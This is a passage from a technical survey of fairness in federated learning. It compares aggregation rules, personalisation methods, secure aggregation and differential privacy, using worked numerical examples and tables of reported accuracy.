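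Liu (2025), in *FedGA*, asks when to intervene. Early in training, clients' updates are similar and the model improves for nearly everyone, and intervening at that stage may even make the final model less fair. FedGA therefore monitors the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |a_i - a_j|}{2(n-1)\sum_i a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's accuracy on client $i$'s validation data and $n$ the number of clients in the round. $G$ is zero if all accuracies are equal. For accuracies of 90%, 80% and 40% it is 0.24. Once $G$ has nearly stopped falling, the server starts to use the weights

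$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(\lambda\, \frac{1-a_i}{\sum_j (1-a_j)}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 3$, the three clients get 13%, 18% and 69%. But the weights depend heavily on the number of clients in the round. With 100 clients and $\lambda = 10$, the highest value Liu tested, a client with twice the average error gets only about 11% more weight than an average one. In large rounds FedGA is therefore close to equal weighting, which by itself can help small clients.

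On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients was 38.9% with FedGA and 30.6% with FedAvg. On one synthetic dataset, their accuracy was 28.9% with FedGA, 11.8% with q-FedAvg and zero with FedAvg. FedFV, which removes conflicts between updates, reached 23.7% on the same dataset, but results for both FedFV and FedGA varied by about eight points between runs, so the gap between them could be due to chance.

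### Finding a step that harms no client

A server can compare the directions of clients' updates instead of choosing weights. Two updates conflict if their inner product is negative, meaning they point more than 90 degrees apart. If the server takes a small step $g$, client $i$'s loss changes by about $\nabla F_i \cdot g$. The client's update points roughly opposite to its gradient, so a step that conflicts with the update probably raises the client's loss.

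FedFV, the method from *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging*, removes such conflicts before averaging. If client $i$'s update $u$ conflicts with another client's update $v$, the server subtracts the conflicting part:

$$u \leftarrow u - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

The result is at right angles to $v$ and no longer conflicts with it. Corrections for different clients can interfere with each other, so their order matters. FedFV goes through the clients from lowest to highest loss, which puts the correction for the worst-served client last.

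Wang, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *CRAFT*, solve for all the clients in a round at once. Their method starts from the direction of the previous round's step and makes the smallest change that gives every client some progress:

1. The server scales each client's update to length one, giving a direction $u_i$.
2. It scales the previous round's step in the same way and uses it as the reference $\hat g$.
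3. It sets a positive target $\rho_i$ for each client, equal to the client's share of the round's data.
4. It finds the step closest to $\hat g$ whose inner product with every $u_i$ is exactly $\rho_i$.

If the rows of the matrix $U$ are the clients' directions, the solution is

$$g = \hat g + U^{\dagger}(\rho - U\hat g)$$

where $U^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that picks the smallest correction. The server repeats steps 1 to 4 for each layer of the network separately, so a severe conflict in one layer doesn't affect the others.

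Suppose a model has three parameters and two clients. Client 1 has 90% of the data and the direction $(1, 0, 0)$. Client 2 has 10% and the direction $(-0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The weighted average is $(0.84, 0.08, 0)$, whose inner product with client 2's direction is $-0.44$, so this step would make the model worse for client 2. If the previous direction was $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$, CRAFT takes the step $(0.9, 0.8, 0.6)$. Its inner products with the two clients' directions are 0.9 and 0.1, as required. The third component stays at 0.6 because both clients' directions are zero there.

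Scaling every update to length one removes the extra influence that a large client gains from taking more local steps. But the targets still depend on dataset size, so a client with 1% of the data gets a target of 0.01. Wang and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest basing the targets on clients' losses instead.

No such method can resolve every disagreement. In the hospital example with a single number, moving the number within the range from 4 to 14 helps one side and harms the other, so the search for a harmless step stops at the point where it enters that range. Neural networks have far more parameters than a round has clients, so there is usually a step that helps everyone in the round. Even then, the guarantee covers only small steps and only clients whose updates the server has.

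### FedPCD: correcting the average only when necessary

FedPCD, by Irshaid and colleagues, starts from the current round's ordinary average instead of the previous step. The server scales the average and all client updates to length one and solves

$$\min_d \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|d - g_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i \cdot d \ge \tau \text{ for every client } i$$

where $g_0$ is the direction of the average and $\tau$ is a small minimum, between 0.005 and 0.1 in the experiments. If the average already gives every client this much progress, the server leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest sufficient correction and restores the original length. In the example with two clients and $\tau = 0.02$, the average $(0.84, 0.08, 0)$ becomes about $(0.66, 0.52, 0)$. Client 1 gives up about a fifth of its progress, and client 2 now gains slightly instead of losing.

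Irshaid and colleagues compared FedPCD with ten other methods, using 100 clients and five random seeds. The table shows two of the 18 test settings: CIFAR-10 with extreme differences between clients and 5% of them taking part in each round, and CIFAR-100 with somewhat smaller differences and 10% taking part. FedLF is an earlier method that resolves conflicts layer by layer. For FedPCD, each column shows the best result among six values of $\tau$, so the comparison slightly favours it.

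| Method | CIFAR-10: average (%) | Worst tenth (%) | Standard deviation | CIFAR-100: average (%) | Worst tenth (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 48.1 | 18.7 | 19.6 | 16.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| AFL | 26.8 | 7.2 | 18.5 | 12.3 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| q-FFL | 50.6 | 24.0 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| FedFV | 61.5 | 33.9 | 15.5 | 25.7 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| FedLF | 65.6 | 38.6 | 13.0 | 20.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
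| CRAFT | 65.1 | 32.0 | 15.5 | 28.7 | 17.5 | 7.0 |
| FedPCD | 71.9 | 52.9 | 10.1 | 32.5 | 20.7 | 7.1 |

FedPCD had the highest average accuracy in all 18 settings and the highest accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients in 17. The exception was a test on Fashion-MNIST, where FedLF reached 65.7% for that tenth and FedPCD 63.2%.

The older methods performed much worse than their reputation suggests. Across the six CIFAR-10 settings, q-FFL reduced the variance by only about 1% to 23% compared with FedAvg. AFL is designed to help the worst-served clients, but it left them worse off than FedAvg did in both settings in the table. With only 5 or 10 clients in a round, the worst-served client present may be much better served than the worst-served client overall, and concentrating on it wastes most of the other updates. AFL did help on Fashion-MNIST, an easier task, where it raised the accuracy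 of the worst tenth of clients from 30.5% to 44.7% in one setting.

Part of the newer methods' advantage comes from faster training. FedPCD reached FedAvg's final accuracy in 10% to 44% as many rounds. In the CRAFT experiments on handwriting, AFL and q-FedAvg reached about 30% accuracy for the worst tenth of clients, no better than plain FedAvg. FedAvg with server momentum, which has no fairness rule, reached 40.8%, and CRAFT reached 47.4%. Improving ordinary training may therefore be a good first step towards helping the worst-served clients.

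The size of the gain also depends on the test. In CRAFT's own evaluation on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients and 100 per round, CRAFT averaged 80.6% accuracy and FedAvg 35.6%. Without the separate treatment of layers, CRAFT reached only 46.2%. When Irshaid and colleagues tested it with similarly uneven data, but 100 clients and a different network, CRAFT reached 74.8% and FedAvg 64.4%.

### When a high loss doesn't mean that a client needs help

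Weighting clients by their loss favours those with bad data as well as those the model has neglected. Suppose a client's labels are random choices among ten classes. Its average loss on new examples can't fall below about 2.3. If every other client's loss is 0.2, its weight is about 11.5 times theirs at $q = 1$ and about 200,000 times at $q = 5$. Training would then mostly fit the model to labels that contain no information. Correct but difficult data can have a similar effect, as with the coin-toss client.

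Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) partly address noisy labels in *FEDEBA+*. Each client's weight grows exponentially with its loss, but they add a second term to the loss that penalises the model for changing its prediction when an example changes slightly. They report that this preserved both fairness and overall accuracy in tests with noisy labels. Restricting the range of the losses, as in AAggFF, also limits the damage. Neither method shows how low a client's loss could go with a better model, which a server would need to know to decide which clients are being neglected.

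Rules that resolve conflicts depend less on the size of the loss, but they also don't account for data quality. FedPCD guarantees a client with random labels the same minimum progress as any other client in the round, although a low $\tau$ limits the harm from this.

Another objection is that a rule may make accuracy more even by lowering it for better-served clients instead of raising it for the others. AFL had the lowest standard deviation in all six CIFAR-100 settings, but its average accuracy was between 5.6% and 14.6%, while the best method in each setting reached between 18.3% and 36.5%. Some of this trade-off is avoidable, since CRAFT and FedPCD raised both the average accuracy and the accuracy of the worst tenth of clients in experiments, but it is unavoidable in the hospital example.

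### Keeping absent clients in view

All these rules use only the updates and losses that reach the server. q-FedAvg couldn't protect clients below a speed threshold, and its advantage over FedAvg shrank in simulations with real phone records.

FedFV and FedPCD can use stored updates to represent clients that are absent. FedPCD keeps each client's latest update for up to $H$ rounds and requires the new step to agree with it too. If a fraction $\rho$ of the $N$ clients takes part in each round, chosen at random, the expected number of clients represented is

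$$N\left(1-(1-\rho)^{H+1}\right)$$

With 100 clients, 5% participation and $H = 10$, the server takes about 43 clients into account instead of 5. A phone that takes part in only 2% of rounds would still influence about 20% of them.

MIFA adds old updates directly to the average, whereas FedPCD uses them only to check the direction of a step that it computes from current updates. Outdated information is therefore probably less harmful in FedPCD, but an old update may still force a correction that the client no longer needs. The server must also recognise clients when they return. A client that has never reported, or has not reported for more than $H$ rounds, has no influence.

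### FedLBW: more weight for well-trained models

*FedLBW* (Kundroo, Singh and Kim, 2026) does the opposite and favours clients whose models have lower loss. After local training, the server tests each client's model on a small, class-balanced dataset that it holds, and weights the model by the inverse of its loss. A client with a loss of 0.2 gets five times the weight of a client with a loss of 1.0, whereas q-FFL at $q = 1$ would give it one fifth.

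The two methods measure loss differently, though. q-FFL uses the *shared* model's loss on the *client's* data, which is high if the model serves the client badly. FedLBW uses the loss of the *client's* locally trained model on the *server's* data, which is high if that model works poorly for the population the server's data is meant to represent. A clinic with rare cases would probably have a high loss by both measures, so q-FFL would give it more weight and FedLBW would give it less.

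Kundroo and colleagues report up to 7.6% higher accuracy than the other methods they tested on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, and much better accuracy when many clients dropped out. They argue that dataset size is a poor guide to quality and that their rule rewards clients for training well. This is reasonable if the server's test data represent everyone the model should serve. But a client that holds only two of ten classes can train perfectly and still produce a model that fails on the other eight, so the rule penalises it for having unusual data.

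### What the server has to take on trust

FedLBW has an advantage over q-FedAvg and FedGA because its server measures the losses itself. In q-FedAvg, each client calculates its own loss and scales its own update, and in FedGA each client reports its own validation accuracy. Size-based weights already give clients a reason to overstate how much data they have, and loss-based weights also give them a reason to overstate their loss. That incentive grows as the server favours poorly served clients more strongly.

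A client can also manipulate the update itself. *FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies "selfish" clients, which exaggerate their updates to make the shared model work especially well on their own data. Unlike an attack, this isn't meant to damage the model, but it may do so as a side effect. In simulations with 50 clients, one selfish client could raise accuracy on its own data by up to 39% and more than quadruple the variance across clients. When 15 clients did this, they largely cancelled each other out, and the model became worse for all clients, including the selfish ones.

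The defence relies on a proof that a selfish update must be longer than an honest one to have any effect. The server compares the length of each update with the median and flags those that are unusually long. It blends each flagged update with the median update until the result has a typical length, rather than discarding it, because the client's data may be valuable and other people may have similar data. A separate rule, based on q-FFL, adjusts each client's weight according to how its loss compares with the median. q-FFL alone reduced the instability when clients were only slightly selfish, but it didn't prevent large losses of accuracy when they were more selfish.

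In the tests, the chosen threshold caught all the selfish clients but also flagged some honest ones. On real data, honest clients with large datasets, whose updates are usually longer, would be at risk of being flagged, as would those with unusual data. Blending their updates with the median would remove some of what makes them different.

In *Fairis*, Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) consider a different kind of manipulation, in which a bank trains a model that is accurate overall but treats demographic groups unequally. Each client reports a score $b_i$ between 0 and 1, which measures how much better its model recognises positive cases in one group than in another. The server weights each client in proportion to $\eta - b_i$, where $\eta$ is slightly above 1. With $\eta = 1.01$, two clients with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 get 89% and 11% of the weight. Every client keeps some weight,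 so the people it serves are still represented.

On a Taiwanese credit dataset, the rule cut a manipulative client's weight by 41% to 54% compared with equal weighting. It offered no protection when the honest clients' models were already unfair, because the manipulator then didn't stand out. Trivedi and colleagues assume that clients report their scores honestly, and acknowledge that a client could evade the rule by reporting a falsely low score. Preventing this would require proof that the client calculated the score correctly, not just confirmation of who sent it.

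A server with its own test data could check some of the losses that clients report, but only for the kinds of data it holds. If a clinic with rare cases reports a high loss, the server may have no data from comparable patients to check it against.

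## When the shared model is worse than training alone, and what local adaptation recovers

A client can judge the shared model without relying on the server by setting aside some of its own labelled records and comparing three models on them: one it trained alone, the shared model, and the shared model after further training on the client's data. *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026) defines the harm to a client as its accuracy when training alone minus its accuracy in the federation, with the same computing budget for both.

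The shared model harms a client when it is less accurate than the model the client could train alone, even if its accuracy is high. A client that gets 90% accuracy from the shared model is worse off if it could have reached 95% by itself, while a client that gets 60% is much better off if it could have reached only 40%.

### Too little data or the wrong model

Suppose a client wants to estimate a single number, such as its patients' average length of stay. If it trains alone, it averages its $n$ examples, and the expected squared error is $s/n$, where $s$ is the variance of the examples. The shared model's squared error is $b^2$, where $b$ is the distance between its estimate and the client's true value. With $s = 4$ and $n = 20$, training alone gives an expected error of 0.20. A shared model with $b = 0.3$ does better, with an error of 0.09, but one with $b = 0.6$ does worse, with an error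 of 0.36.

The client can also mix the two models. If it gives its own model a weight of $w$, the error is

$$w^2\,\frac{s}{n} + (1-w)^2\, b^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } w = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + s/n}$$

At a distance of 0.6, the best weight is 64% and the error is about 0.13. At 0.3, the best weight is 31% and the error is about 0.06. In both cases the mixture has a lower error than either model alone.

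The example assumes that the shared model has no noise of its own, that the client's data had no part in training it, and that the client knows $b$. The last assumption is the least realistic. The client can measure only the distance between its own average and the shared model, and with 20 examples that average is typically off by 0.45. If the true distance is 0.3 and the client mixes as if it were 0.6, its error is about 0.094, slightly worse than if it had used the shared model alone.

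Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, calculate exact errors without the first two assumptions. In their example, three clients have a noise variance of 10, and their true values have a variance of 1.

| Examples per client | Error when training alone | Error of the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2, 2, 0.4 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

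Clients of equal size benefit from sharing a model if each has fewer examples than the noise variance divided by the variance between clients, which is ten here. In the middle row, the large client does slightly worse by joining than by training alone. It also pulls the average strongly towards its own value, so the two small clients would do best sharing only with each other, with an error of 1.5. They still do better sharing with the large client than training alone.

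*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves that a similar threshold exists for a broad class of losses. If clients' data differ by less than a certain amount, FedAvg is optimal in the worst case. Otherwise, training alone is optimal in the worst case. Results of this type usually ignore constant factors, so mixing the shared and local models can still help. In the one-number example, mixing can at most halve the error of the better model.

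Donahue and Kleinberg also prove that a client that mixes optimally always does better than alone, on average over the possible clients and samples. A particular client can still lose. Suppose its true value is 0.6, the shared model predicts 0, and the client's own average happens to be 0.5. Any move towards the shared model then increases the error. Jiang and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Federated Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Clients*, derive the general condition. If $L$ is the client's own prediction, $F$ the shared one and $Y$ the true outcome, some amount of mixing helps only if

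$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - L)(F - L)\big] > 0$$

The shared model must tend to differ from the local one in the direction of the local model's errors. To check this, the client needs labelled data that neither model has used.

### Reddit users who would have done better alone

Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, compared a shared next-word model with models trained separately for each of 80,000 Reddit users, who had 150 to 500 posts each. They tested both on each user's latest posts. They also tried two protective versions of averaging. One clips updates and adds noise for differential privacy. The other guards against malicious clients by taking the median of the updates for each parameter, which largely ignores unusual values.

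Each user's device could then adapt the shared model locally. Yu and colleagues tried retraining the whole model, retraining only its top layer, and two methods that keep the adapted model close to the shared one. The table shows the share of users for whom the federated model was less accurate than a model trained only on their own data. The last column appears to use the best adaptation method for each user, which would somewhat overstate the benefit of adaptation.

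| How the server combined updates | Before adaptation (%) | After adaptation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.22 | 0.04 |
| With differential privacy | 21.16 | 1.85 |
| Median | 52.15 | 18.72 |

With plain averaging, local adaptation raised mean accuracy by 2.3 points and left only 28 users worse off than if they had trained alone. Nearly a fifth of users were still worse off after adaptation when the shared model was built with the median. Yu and colleagues suspect that the median kept these users from contributing at all, so that the shared model was too poor a starting point for them.

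Under plain averaging, 7,377 users got a shared model that was less accurate for them than one trained on their data alone. They tended to write short, repetitive posts unlike anyone else's, which a small local model can predict well. The shared model's average accuracy was 20.3% on their posts and 20.0% across all users, so they could not be identified by measuring how evenly the model serves its clients. When Yu and colleagues retrained without them, accuracy for the remaining users hardly changed.

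### Ditto: a personal model tied to the shared one

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, proposed personal models as a way to make accuracy more even. The server trains a shared model $x^*$ as usual, and each client also trains a personal model $v_i$ by minimising

$$F_i(v_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v_i - x^*\|^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the client trains alone, and with a very large $\lambda$ it gets the shared model. For estimating a single number without malicious clients, the best $\lambda$ is the noise variance divided by the product of $n$ and the variance between clients. This gives the same mixture as the formula above, with the typical squared distance between clients in place of $b^2$. Clients with more data should therefore rely less on the shared model.

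The table shows average accuracy across clients, with the standard deviation in brackets. TERM is one of the rules that weight clients by their loss.

| Data | Alone (%) | Shared (%) | TERM (%) | Ditto (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.6 (10) | 91.1 (8) | 90.9 (7) | 94.3 (6) |
| FEMNIST | 62.8 (15) | 80.4 (11) | 80.9 (11) | 83.4 (9) |

Ditto was more accurate than TERM, and its accuracy was slightly more even across clients. It was also less affected by bad labels. When 20% of the Fashion-MNIST clients had random labels, TERM's accuracy for the other clients fell to 75.1%, while Ditto's stayed at 94.4%.

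On images of celebrities' faces, however, personal models made almost no difference. Accuracy was 91.1% for the shared model and 91.4% for Ditto, with a standard deviation of 18 to 19 points for both. Li and colleagues also had each client choose $\lambda$ on its own validation data, but clients with fewer than four validation examples, where a poor choice is hardest to notice, had to use a fixed value.

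### Hospitals that lose while the average rises

Averages across clients can hide the clients that would do better training alone. Mueller and Street (2026), in *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning*, counted these clients for several personalised methods. In one test, 50 intensive-care hospitals used data from the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one for patients who died and one for those who survived. The last column counts hospitals that did more than half a point worse than they did training alone.

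| Method | What clients share | Balanced accuracy (%) | Hospitals worse off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | Nothing | 66.2 | – |
| FedTGP | Typical features of each class | 61.0 | 67 |
| FedGH | A final layer | 66.7 | 51 |
| pFedMoE | A feature extractor | 66.6 | 47 |
| dFLMoE | Each client's final layer | 65.8 | 45 |
| FML | A small auxiliary model | 68.1 | 32 |
| FedDES | Complete models | 73.1 | 15 |

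FML raised the average by almost two points, but about a third of the hospitals scored lower than they did alone. Some of these losses are surely due to chance, because the smallest hospitals had only about 45 test patients each. If ten of those patients died, missing one more death would lower balanced accuracy by five points. A method that made no difference would leave nearly half of the hospitals scoring lower, which is roughly the result for FedGH, pFedMoE and dFLMoE. FedTGP probably did real harm, since its average also fell by five points. The comparison doesn't include plain FedAvg, so the number of hospitals that ordinary averaging would harm is unknown.

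In FedDES, Mueller and Street's own method, the hospitals exchange complete models instead of averaging parameters. Each hospital trains a "router" that selects which models to use for each patient. This removes the shared average in which one hospital could outweigh another, but every hospital has to store and run 50 models and share its own with the others.

A client whose accuracy improves overall can still do worse on many individual cases. On DomainNet, a collection of photos, sketches and paintings, FML corrected the local model's mistakes on 12.6% of test images but introduced new mistakes on 8.6%, for a net gain of 4 percentage points. In a hospital, the new mistakes could all affect patients from one group.

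### Low accuracy at a school with plenty of data

A shared model can perform poorly for a client for reasons other than a shortage of data. In *FedCD*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether students would answer exercises correctly, with 21 schools as clients. The table shows five of the schools.

| School | Answers on record | Correct answers (%) | FedAvg accuracy (%) |
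|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23,003 | 68.8 | 69.2 |
| 1 | 18,175 | 57.3 | 62.4 |
| 9 | 5,645 | 29.1 | 35.5 |
| 19 | 1,077 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
| 20 | 863 | 37.9 | 41.1 |

School 9 has five times as much data as School 19, but less than half the accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the low share of correct answers at School 9. The figures suggest that FedAvg mostly predicted that answers would be correct. A model that always did so would score the percentages in the third column, and FedAvg did little better. At School 9, always predicting a *wrong* answer would have scored 70.9%, twice as much as FedAvg.

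In FedCD, schools share only the parameters that describe the exercises, such as their difficulty. Each school keeps its own parameters for its students and for predicting answers from ability and difficulty. With this split, accuracy at the five schools ranged from 69.8% to 79.4%. At School 9, much of the improvement could come simply from learning that most answers there are wrong.

Sharing the exercise parameters did help, though. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that kept these private too, so that each school in effect trained alone. For five schools with below-average accuracy, FedCD did 3 to 6 points better than this version, while the average over all schools rose by only 0.6 points. Schools can therefore differ in how well their students do and still learn from each other which exercises are hard.

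### When adaptation makes the model worse

In *Motley*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested adaptation on clients that had taken no part in training, which is true of most phones in a large population. Each client fine-tuned the shared model, meaning it continued the training, on half of its own examples and tested the result on the other half.

| Task | Alone (%) | Shared (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Clients worse off after fine-tuning (%) |
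|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (EMNIST) | 59.4 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 5.2 |
| Next word (Stack Overflow) | 6.2 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 14 |
| Landmark photos | 17.3 | 56.4 | 77.3 | 5.6 |
| Next word (English and Spanish talks) | 5.6 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 40 |

Clients had an average of only 113 to 397 examples each, so training alone was a poor option on every task. Fine-tuning helped a lot on the two image tasks, where it also made accuracy more even across clients. On the talks, it barely helped on average and made the model worse for two in five clients.

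The clients that lost accuracy tended to have few examples for fine-tuning. Some of the apparent losses are also just noise from small test sets. Another cause is that all clients used the same learning rate and number of passes, which suited most but not all of them. The learning rate with the highest average accuracy was not the one that harmed the fewest clients. When Wu and colleagues let each Stack Overflow client choose its own settings, the results were worse, presumably because the clients had too little data to choose well.

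More fine-tuning also made models less accurate on other clients' data. This matters if a client's own data change later, for example when a clinic starts treating a new group of patients.

One safeguard is to keep the adapted model only if it is more accurate than the shared one on held-out data. But with 20 held-out examples, one prediction changes accuracy by five points, so the check is unreliable for clients with little data, which need it most.

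### Does personalisation make skewed averaging harmless?

The one-number example gives a fairly clear answer. Suppose the server's weighting moves the shared model from 0.3 to 0.6 away from a client's true value, and the client then mixes it with its own model in the best possible way. With a noise variance of 4, the errors are:

| Client's examples | Training alone | Best mixture at distance 0.3 | Best mixture at distance 0.6 |
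|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.086 | 0.305 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.062 | 0.129 |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.00196 | 0.00199 |

The skew makes no practical difference to the client with 2,000 examples, but it doubles the error for the client with 20 and more than triples it for the client with two. Personalisation therefore protects clients with plenty of data from the skew, while those with little data still depend on the shared model.

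Yu and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because users with few words and a small vocabulary gained the most from adaptation. But the ratio $s/n$ matters more than $n$ alone, and simple text probably has a low $s$, so a short history can be enough. Every user in that study also had at least 150 posts, so a clinic with 20 varied and complicated cases is in a much weaker position to adapt the model.

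Adaptation also requires labels. A keyboard gets them automatically, because the next word the user types is the right answer, but a clinic may have to pay a specialist to label its scans. The client also needs computing power. Standard Ditto, for example, trains two models on each device and stores the personal one between rounds. Phones excluded only because of a slow connection can often do this, which is why pFedMe's personal models stayed accurate when such phones were ineligible. A phone with too little memory for federated training probably can't adapt the model either.

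New devices have no local data when they first use the model, so they fall in the top row of the table. Until they collect enough examples, the quality of their predictions depends entirely on whose updates reached the server.

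## How privacy protection changes who is heard

Keeping data on a phone doesn't by itself keep it private, because an update can reveal what the phone's owner typed. Many language models have parameters for each word that change only if the word occurs in the training text, so anyone who can read an update can list the words in that text. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the clients' updates, but it also rules out some ways of correcting unequal influence. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the finished model, so it changes clients' influence directly.

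### Adding up updates that the server can't read

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, hide each update behind random numbers that cancel in the sum. For every parameter, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, so a masked update looks completely random. Here three clients add up 5, 7 and 9, with numbers wrapping around at 100:

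| Client | Update | Mask of A and B | Mask of A and C | Mask of B and C | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +30 | +50 | – | 85 |
| B | 7 | −30 | – | +10 | 87 |
| C | 9 | – | −50 | −10 | 49 |

The uploads add up to 221, which wraps around to 21, the correct sum.

If C loses its connection before uploading, its masks no longer cancel. The other two uploads add up to 72 after wrapping, when the answer should be 12. The protocol repairs this with secret shares:

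1. Before uploading, each client splits the secret behind its masks into shares and gives one to every other client. Any $t$ shares are enough to reconstruct the secret, and fewer reveal nothing.
2. The clients send their masked updates, and the server waits for at least $t$ of them.
3. The server tells these survivors which clients are missing.
4. The survivors send their shares of the missing clients' secrets. The server reconstructs the leftover masks, here 50 and 10, and subtracts them.

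If C's update arrived just after step 4, the server could read it. Each client therefore also adds a private mask, which no other client uses, and distributes shares of it. For each client, the survivors reveal either the shares of its pairwise masks or the shares of its private mask, never both. A late update stays unreadable, so the server can't add it to the round. A method like FARe-DUST, which adds stragglers' updates to the rounds they came from, would have to collect them in a separate secure sum.

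The threshold $t$ must be more than half of the clients if the server follows the protocol. It rises to two thirds if the server might misreport which clients dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read some clients' memory. If fewer than $t$ clients remain, the server can't remove the masks, and every client's work in that round is lost. Suppose ten hospitals each report in 90% of rounds, independently of each other. With a threshold of six, about 0.2% of rounds fail, and with a threshold of eight, 7% do. If the hospitals report in only 70% of rounds, the failure rates are 15% and 62%. Strong protection is therefore hardest to maintain in federations with poor connections, where unreliable clients can also make the reliable ones lose their influence.

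The protocol also makes uploads take longer. With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. A 200-second upload would then take about 346 seconds, making a slow phone more likely to miss the deadline.

### What the server can still correct

Secure aggregation hides what clients send, but the server still knows which clients took part. Many corrections also remain possible because clients can scale their own updates. To weight by dataset size, for example, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples and sends that number along with it, both masked. The server divides one total by the other without learning how much data any client has. Other methods fare as follows:

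| Method | What happens when the server sees only sums |
|---|---|
| FedNova | Each client divides its update by its own number of steps |
| FedAU | Each client multiplies its update by its own average interval between participations |
| q-FedAvg | Each client scales its update by its loss and sends its part of the denominator as another masked number |
| FedGA | The server first adds up the clients' errors and sends back the total, so that each client can calculate its weight |
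| MIFA | Each client stores its own last update and sends only the difference from the new one |
| FedFV, CRAFT, FedPCD | Not possible with a plain sum, because the server has to compare individual updates |
| FedLBW, FairRFL | Not possible with a plain sum, because the server has to test or measure individual updates |

Secure aggregation rules out FedPCD, which gave the best results for poorly served clients in its own tests. The methods that still work depend on honest clients, because the server can't check whether a client multiplied its update by 5 or by 500. It also can't detect that one hospital's updates always point in the opposite direction from the rest.

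### Clipping and noise

Even a sum can give someone away, for instance if only one person in the world uses a certain phrase. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, adapted federated averaging so that the finished model would hardly depend on any single user. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ only in one user's entire history. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

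$$\Pr[\text{model from } D \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{model from } D' \in S] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, one user's data can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7, apart from the tiny allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 4.6$, the limit is about 100.

To achieve this, the system first clips each update to a maximum length $C$, then adds up the clipped updates, adds random noise with standard deviation $zC$ to every parameter, and divides by the number of clients $m$:

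$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{i} \Delta_i \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_i\|}\Big) + \text{noise}\Big)$$

The noise multiplier $z$ sets the strength of the protection. The noise has to grow with $C$ because $C$ is the most that one client can add to the sum.

Clipping reduces the advantage of clients that take many local steps. If $C$ is 1, updates of length 10 and length 1 both have length 1 after clipping. McMahan and colleagues also cap the weight that a client gets for its dataset size. With a cap of 100 examples, clients with 900, 90 and 10 examples have weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If clipping also makes their updates equally long, their shares are 50%, 45% and 5%, compared with 99%, 0.99% and 0.012% in ordinary FedAvg with small steps. Google's keyboard system goes further and gives every phone in a round the same weight.

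However, clipping also limits clients whose updates are large because the model fits their data poorly. In the AFL example, the average stay is 4 days at nine hospitals and 14 at the tenth. If each hospital trains all the way to its own average, its update is the difference between that average and the current prediction. With $C$ set to one day, clipping limits the tenth hospital's update to one day, however wrong the prediction is. The prediction then settles at 4.1 days, compared with 5 without clipping, and the error at the tenth hospital grows from 9 days to 9.9.

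Strong clipping in effect lets the majority of clients decide which direction the model moves. This can also help small clients. Suppose the best value is 0 for the client with 900 examples and 10 for the two smaller clients. With equal weights, a $C$ of 1 and full local training, the model moves to 9.5. Clipping limits the influence of a client with a lot of data, but it doesn't protect a minority of clients from the majority.

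McMahan and colleagues would ideally set the clipping limit $C$ high enough to leave nearly all updates unchanged, but a higher limit requires more noise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Google chose the limit for its keyboard. They estimated the median length of the updates, which was about 5 for British English, and could then use that as the fixed limit. Clipping at the median shortens about half of the updates.

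Noise affects rare features most. Google's keyboard models used $z = 7$ and at least 6,500 phones per round. With $C = 5$, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 35. Suppose each phone that uses a word pushes one of the word's parameters by 0.1. If half of 6,500 phones use the word, the total push is 325, far above the noise. If one phone in a thousand uses it, the total push is 0.65. With independent noise in each round, it would take about 2,900 rounds for the accumulated push to match the accumulated noise. Google's algorithm, DP-FTRL, needs fewer rounds because it coordinates the noise between rounds so that part of it cancels.

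### When clients drop out, accuracy or privacy suffers

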